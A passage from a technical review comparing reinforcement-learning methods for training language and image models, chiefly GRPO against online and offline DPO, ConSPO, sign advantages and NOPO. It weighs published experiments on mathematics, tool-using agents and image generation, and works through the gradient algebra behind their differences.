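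The training set had only 5,600 prompts, so the pairs had less time to go out of date than in the Meta runs, which may be part of why offline DPO did so well. Tong and colleagues also tried several rounds of DPO with new images. This raised scores further on the familiar prompts, but after several rounds it lowered performance on GenEval. Because the rewards were graded, GRPO's division by the standard deviation could have distorted the size of the differences between images, so these results are weak evidence about right-or-wrong rewards. They show that the advantage of fresh data depends on the task and on how long training lasts.

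### When GRPO came out ahead

*ARPO* (2025) compared the methods on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, with the same tasks and the same number of rollouts for each method. GRPO completed 26.0% of the tasks. Offline DPO, trained on one random success and one random failure per task, completed 22.4%. KTO, which learns from separately labelled good and bad attempts instead of pairs, completed 24.6%. The gap between GRPO and DPO is smaller than the gap between offline and online DPO on Math500, so offline DPO's use of old data could explain all of it. *ARPO* did not include an online DPO run, which would have tested this explanation.

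An image-generation experiment used fresher pairs. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium; its method is unrelated to the agent-training method of the same name mentioned earlier. Each method generated 24 images per prompt, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Online DPO did better than offline DPO, but GRPO beat both by what the paper calls a significant margin. A search over β didn't close the gap, and very small values could make training collapse.

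The runs differed in two relevant ways besides the update rule, which the paper describes as the only difference. First, the online DPO run refreshed its generating model only every 40 steps, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call semi-online. On mathematics, even 100 steps did no harm, so this may not explain much. Second, the two methods measured the probability of an image differently. *Flow-GRPO* adds random noise to each step of image generation, which gives every step a definite probability, while DPO for models of this kind uses an approximation based on prediction errors. The algebra that links 2-GRPO and DPO on text requires both to use the same log-probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly here.

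Truong and colleagues found larger gaps for agents that use tools, even though DPO used fresh rollouts. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require searching for several facts, DPO on whole trajectories scored 61.6% and GRPO 69.6%. DPO scored 21.3% and GRPO 33.1% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and DPO scored 30.0% and GRPO 40.0% on the 2024 AIME competition. DPO improved on the untrained agent by only 3.2 points on Bamboogle and 4.1 on GAIA.

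The way the pairs were built may be responsible. Each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of four rollouts. A correct answer scored 1, and every rollout lost small penalties for tool calls and extra steps. If all four answers are wrong, the penalties alone determine the pair, and DPO favors the attempt that stopped soonest. Unless the trainer removes such groups, their pairs get the same weight at the start of training as pairs with one right and one wrong answer. At a pass rate of 0.1, about two thirds of groups of four contain only wrong answers. Small bonuses cause the same tie-breaking problem in 2-GRPO, and a strict right-or-wrong label would have avoided it.

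*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the Meta result. It also used NuminaMath problems and right-or-wrong rewards, but trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at an average of 23.6% on three benchmarks. GRPO with four rollouts per problem raised this average to 56.3%, while iterative DPO, which generates new pairs from intermediate versions of the model, raised it to 48.8%. About two thirds of the gap came from Minerva Math, where GRPO scored 45.5% and DPO 31.2%. On Math500 the gap was 5.3 points.

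This comparison differs from Meta's in several ways. Iterative DPO usually refreshes its data only between training rounds and measures margins against the starting model, the reference that led to collapse in Meta's runs. Xiong and colleagues also ran it with different software from the other methods. They say they tuned every method to its best performance, so poor settings are less likely to explain the results.

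Another of their results suggests that group comparisons weren't the main reason for the gap. Plain REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, averaged 53.9%. It never compares a response with others on the same problem, yet it beat iterative DPO by 5.1 points and scored only 2.4 points below GRPO. So most of GRPO's lead over DPO in these runs must come from something it shares with REINFORCE, such as fresher rollouts, the software or the lack of a logistic weight.

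## Experiments that add to or remove the contrast

Xiong and colleagues came close to GRPO's accuracy with a method that never compares two answers to the same problem. Other researchers have tested how much that comparison matters by adding to it or removing it. If the contrast between right and wrong answers is all that matters, an extra pairwise loss on the same rollouts should add little, and a model should learn nothing from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Both predictions fail in some experiments. However, most methods that beat GRPO also change how much each prompt counts, how the loss treats repeated updates or how much of the data it uses, so their gains rarely have a single explanation.

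### An extra DPO term

*AMIR-GRPO* adds a DPO-style term to the ordinary GRPO objective. It forms every pair of responses in a group whose rewards differ by more than a set margin, treats the better response $i$ as preferred to the worse response $j$, and maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)}\ \log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell_i-\ell_i^{\text{ref}})-(\ell_j-\ell_j^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big),$$

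where $\ell$ is a response's log-probability divided by its length. The trainer adjusts λ during the run to keep the two parts in proportion.

With right-or-wrong rewards and a reference equal to the policy, the extra term would push the policy in the same direction as Dr. GRPO on each group, apart from the averaging over length. It could therefore change only the step size and the balance between prompts. It becomes a different loss once the policy moves away from the reference.

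*AMIR-GRPO* trained three models with three to seven billion parameters on GSM8K, using groups of eight rollouts both with and without the extra term. With the term, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on the GSM8K test and rose by 0.2 to 5.6 points on six other mathematics benchmarks, with the largest gain on the small AMC23 test. The term also lengthened training by 9% to 38%. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

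The rewards also make the result hard to interpret. A response could earn 2 for a correct answer, 0.9 for its format and up to 1 for stating a well-calibrated confidence. Two wrong answers given with confidence 0.9 and 0.1 earn 0.19 and 0.99 for calibration, so the extra term can favour one wrong answer over another. The models became better calibrated than with GRPO alone, so some of the gain may come from pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

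### A different loss on the same groups

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) replaces the GRPO objective altogether. It objects that GRPO gives every right answer in a group the same weight, even if the model already strongly favours some of them over the wrong ones. Its method, ConSPO, maximises the average over right answers $i$ of

$$\tau\log\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{e^{\ell_i/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}},$$

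where $j$ runs over the wrong answers in the group. This follows InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick out one correct item among distractors. With a single wrong answer, it is a DPO loss without a reference model and with length-averaged log-probabilities. A right answer gets a weaker push once it is well ahead of the wrong ones, and the most probable wrong answers get the strongest push down. ConSPO also subtracts a small margin from each right answer's $\ell$, which rises from 0 to 0.01 during training.

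On the distilled 1.5B model that Wu and colleagues also used, ConSPO averaged 44.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. In six other settings, it led by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Both methods used eight rollouts per problem and the same number of passes over the data, and each score comes from the method's best checkpoint. The 1.5B runs also included versions of ConSPO with one part changed:

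| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.0 |
| Plain difference in log-probability instead of InfoNCE | 42.7 |
| InfoNCE with GRPO's clipped probability ratios | 43.4 |
| ConSPO with a fixed margin | 43.9 |
| ConSPO without a margin | 44.1 |
| ConSPO | 44.4 |

The plain difference only contrasts right answers with wrong ones. On fresh rollouts, its first gradient for each group has the same direction as GRPO's, because an average log-probability and an average probability ratio have the same gradient when the ratios are 1. Its 2.7-point gain over GRPO must therefore come from later updates on the same rollouts, from the weights of the groups or from chance. Clipping is a plausible cause, since GMPO and SAPO, two GRPO variants that mainly change the clipping, scored 42.7% and 42.8%.

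The remaining 1.7 points are doubtful evidence that the shape of the loss matters, because ConSPO used τ = 10, which is very high for log-probabilities averaged over tokens. Even if one wrong answer were 2.7 times as probable per token as another, the loss would push it down only about 10% harder. The loss therefore hardly distinguishes between answers with the same verdict.

It does change the weight of each group. When the scores are nearly equal, the coefficient of the contrast is close to $N_-/(N_-+1)$, where $N_-$ is the number of wrong answers. For groups of eight, the coefficients are:

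| Right answers in the group | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ConSPO, nearly equal scores | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Relative to an evenly split group, a group with one right answer gets about 1.65 times as much weight in ConSPO as in GRPO. If the plain version kept GRPO's coefficient, the 1.7 points may come from this extra weight on hard prompts.

The results of changing the margin give a rough idea of the noise. The margin divided by the temperature is 0.001, which changes the gradient by less than 0.1%. Removing the margin should have made no difference, but the average fell by 0.3 points without it and by 0.5 when it was kept fixed. Differences of about half a point in this table are probably due to chance.

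DisCO (Li and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the group objective with one that separates right answers from wrong ones. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, DisCO removes GRPO's difficulty bias and scores responses differently. If removing the bias means giving every mixed group the same coefficient, DisCO moves towards the log-odds weighting of prompts. In the ConSPO experiments, DisCO scored 0.3 to 2.3 points above GRPO in six comparisons. Because it changes both the prompt weights and how responses are scored, we can't tell from these results which change helped.

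### Letting answers see each other

In GRPO, the other answers in a group affect an answer's update only through their rewards. *When Right Meets Wrong* also uses their text. The trainer adds wrong answers from the group to the prompt when it computes the probability of a right answer, and adds right answers when it computes the probability of a wrong one. After training, the prompt contains only the question.

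The method raised scores in 54 of 56 comparisons, which covered two models, four benchmarks and several variants of GRPO. In the other two, scores fell by 0.1 points. Adding the method to standard GRPO raised scores by an average of about 0.7 points with two rollouts and 1.1 points with eight. Without the method, using eight rollouts instead of two raised standard GRPO's scores by about one point. Each score is an average over 32 test runs, not over repeated training runs.

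The method needs no extra rollouts, but the model processes much longer inputs during training, so the compared methods don't use equal computation. The method also changes the probability ratio, because the numerator is an answer's probability with the other answers in the prompt and the denominator is its probability without them. The ratio can therefore differ from 1 even at the first update, and clipping can remove some answers' contribution to the gradient. The gains may come partly from weighting the answers differently.

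If the text itself explains the gains, a contrast pair contains useful information that the 2-GRPO update ignores. That would be a reason to use each pair differently, but not necessarily to sample larger groups.

### Why an all-wrong group can carry signal

GRPO learns nothing from an all-wrong group only because its baseline is the group mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group-relative advantage with the *sign advantage* $A=2r-1$, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the other answers in the group. This is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 1/2 and the advantage doubled.

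Suppose that both rollouts on the fractions problem end in 4/3. The sign advantage changes the logits of 1/2, 4/3 and 2/3 by +0.25, −0.5 and +0.25. Because the probabilities sum to 1, lowering the probability of 4/3 raises the total for the other two answers. Both the right answer, 1/2, and the other wrong answer, 2/3, become more probable, although neither rollout produced them.

A single all-wrong group can also raise another wrong answer more than the right one. If both rollouts end in 2/3, the changes are +0.25 for the right answer, +0.5 for 4/3 and −0.75 for 2/3, so most of the freed probability goes to 4/3. But averaged over the wrong answers the policy might give, the changes are +0.25, −0.167 and −0.083, in the same order, which is the gradient of the pass rate divided by $1-p$. The average direction is correct because the mean scores of right and wrong answers point in opposite directions.

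All-wrong groups, which occur with probability $(1-p)^G$, therefore contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$ to the expected update. Nie and colleagues prove that this is proportional to the gradient of the probability that at least one of $G$ rollouts is right. On a single prompt, though, anything that raises the pass rate also raises that probability, so the theorem is really about how much different prompts count. All-right groups add $p^{G-1}\nabla p$, and mixed groups bring the total to $2\nabla p$. For pairs, this splits evenly:

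$$\underbrace{\nabla p}_{\text{contrast pairs}}+\underbrace{(1-p)\nabla p}_{\text{all-wrong pairs}}+\underbrace{p\,\nabla p}_{\text{all-right pairs}}=2\nabla p .$$

The first part is exactly the expected 2-GRPO update. Ties double it without changing its direction or the balance between prompts.

Any benefit from silent groups therefore has to come from less noise or a larger step. If right and wrong answers have scores of similar size, and the gradient is small compared with the noise, a fixed baseline of 1/2 is less noisy than the mean of a pair for pass rates between about 15% and 85%. Compared with the mean of four rollouts, it is less noisy between about 25% and 75%. Outside these ranges, the fixed baseline is noisier. If the model can never solve a prompt, the gradient of the pass rate is zero, so lowering the probability of wrong answers only adds noise, while GRPO makes no update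 on that prompt.

### Training with sign advantages

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 updates, with groups of four and seven random seeds. Accuracy averaged 73.8% with sign advantages and 28.4% with GRPO, compared with 25.5% before training. (They call the baseline DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.) In one logged GRPO run, 69% of the groups gave no learning signal.

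Two other methods scored in between. One gives answers in silent groups advantages of only ±1/4, and it reached 45.9%. At a pass rate of 0.25, its expected update is 1.02 times the gradient of the pass rate, smaller than GRPO's 1.43 times. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that using the silent groups matters more than the average size of the update. Adding a DPO-like loss on stored pairs of right and wrong answers raised the score to 50.8%, so extra pairs also helped, though far less than full-strength sign advantages.

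The 45-point lead probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning ability. The main test checked the answer after a particular marker in the model's most probable response. When Nie and colleagues instead sampled responses of up to 512 tokens to 200 GSM8K questions, the untrained model already got 81.4% right. GRPO reached 85.3% and sign advantages 93.2%, a lead of 7.9 points, based on one checkpoint for each method. Much of the gain in the main test may therefore come from learning to use the expected format or to finish in time.

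The runs were also very small. Each update used four groups of four rollouts. If groups were independent, about a quarter of GRPO's updates would contain no group with both right and wrong answers. A run used 3,200 rollouts, compared with about 150,000 for 2-GRPO in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Accuracy rose to 81.7% with GRPO and 85.8% with sign advantages when using groups of eight and at least twice as many rollouts per update. The table shows each run's accuracy in per cent. Nie and colleagues tested the models from the first three seeds on MATH-500, a harder benchmark.

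| Seed | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GRPO | 82.2 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K, sign advantages | 93.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 82.6 | 84.2 | – | – |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 | – | – | – | – |
| MATH-500, sign advantages | 43.4 | 21.4 | 23.2 | – | – | – | – |

Every run with sign advantages beat every GRPO run on GSM8K. The average lead was 4.1 points, but it falls to 2.2 without the sign-advantage run that used seed 42. On MATH-500, sign advantages averaged 29.3% and GRPO averaged 32.3%. The sign-advantage run with seed 42 did very well there, but the other two scored about ten points below GRPO. An earlier test with groups of four favoured sign advantages by 36.8% to 31.8%, but it used only one seed.

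The plain REINFORCE runs by Xiong and colleagues, which used the same advantages of 1 and −1, also finished slightly below GRPO. So silent groups can clearly help when rollouts are few and most groups are silent, but their benefit in larger runs is much less clear.

*Prism-GRPO* instead gets its signal from silent groups by adding a quality score. It reached target success rates on four simulated tasks with up to 56% fewer rollouts, but this doesn't show how much a policy can learn from right-or-wrong verdicts alone. *Prism-GRPO* also describes RL-ZVP, a method for language models that uses the uncertainty in the policy's own output rather than a quality score.

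### Learning only from wrong answers

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the right answers from the update. The paper studies verifiers that reliably detect failures but can't certify success. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain an error. On one programming benchmark, 64.5% of the programs written by Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests were wrong.

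Their method builds on Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which researchers developed to make models unlearn unwanted behaviour. For each rejected response, NPO minimises

$$\frac2\beta\log\left(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

This lowers the response's probability with a weight of $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as the response becomes less likely under the policy than under the reference model. When the policy and the reference are the same, the weight is 1 and the update is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. Accepted answers then have an advantage of 0 and rejected answers have an advantage of −1, but the expected update is still the gradient of the measured pass rate. So in principle the policy can improve without updates that directly raise the probability of right answers.

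Xu and colleagues argue that plain NPO is not enough when the policy generates its own wrong answers. Nothing in an all-wrong group shows where the freed probability should go, so the policy may shift to new mistakes, as in the fractions example, where pushing down 2/3 mainly raised the probability of 4/3. Their version, NOPO, therefore multiplies the loss by the share of accepted answers in the group, so all-wrong groups have no effect. All-right groups also have no effect, because they contain nothing to push down.

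NOPO thus removes half of the contrast but still needs groups with both verdicts. When the policy equals the reference, its update on a group with $k$ accepted answers is

$$-\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\bar s_- ,$$

which is exactly the part of the Dr. GRPO update that comes from wrong answers. On average it is proportional to $p\,\nabla p$, with $p$ the measured pass rate, so it gives hard prompts much less weight than 2-GRPO does. Nie and colleagues' sign advantages don't reduce that weight.

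Averaged over five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics, Xu and colleagues report these pass@16 results in per cent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | w-Reinforce, a weighted form of REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 52.1 |

NOPO beat GRPO in nine of the ten individual comparisons. The exception was OlympiadBench with the larger model, where GRPO led by less than half a point.

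Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to no longer rewarding wrong answers that the verifier accepts. But on average, pushing down rejected answers raises accepted answers as much as rewarding them does. Suppose the verifier accepts both 1/2 and 2/3 on the fractions problem and rejects only 4/3. Pushing down rejected answers changes the logits of 1/2 and 2/3 by an average of +0.125 each and the logit of 4/3 by an average of −0.25. Rewarding accepted answers gives the same averages.

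The two methods can still differ in individual updates. Rewarding an accepted answer concentrates probability on that answer, while pushing down a rejected one spreads probability over all the others. Pushing down rejected answers could therefore preserve more variety, which helps pass@16 because only one of the 16 attempts has to be right. NOPO's fading weight and its lower weight on hard prompts may also have helped. The gains therefore don't show that training on right answers is useless, especially when the verifier makes no mistakes.

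### Which results count against contrast pairs

The runs with sign advantages and groups of four are the strongest evidence here against the claim that fresh contrast pairs are enough. Both methods had the same number of rollouts, and the one that also used silent groups (all right or all wrong) learned more. But that method used a fixed baseline, which doesn't depend on the group, so these results are equally strong evidence against the need for group-relative advantages.

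ConSPO's results are evidence against GRPO's particular loss and weights, but not against contrast pairs, because ConSPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and still learns entirely from right and wrong answers to the same problem. A test of the loss's shape alone would need to give ConSPO and GRPO the same group weights and limit both to one update per batch. The version with the plain difference in log-probability comes closest to such a test, and it achieved more than half of ConSPO's gain over GRPO.
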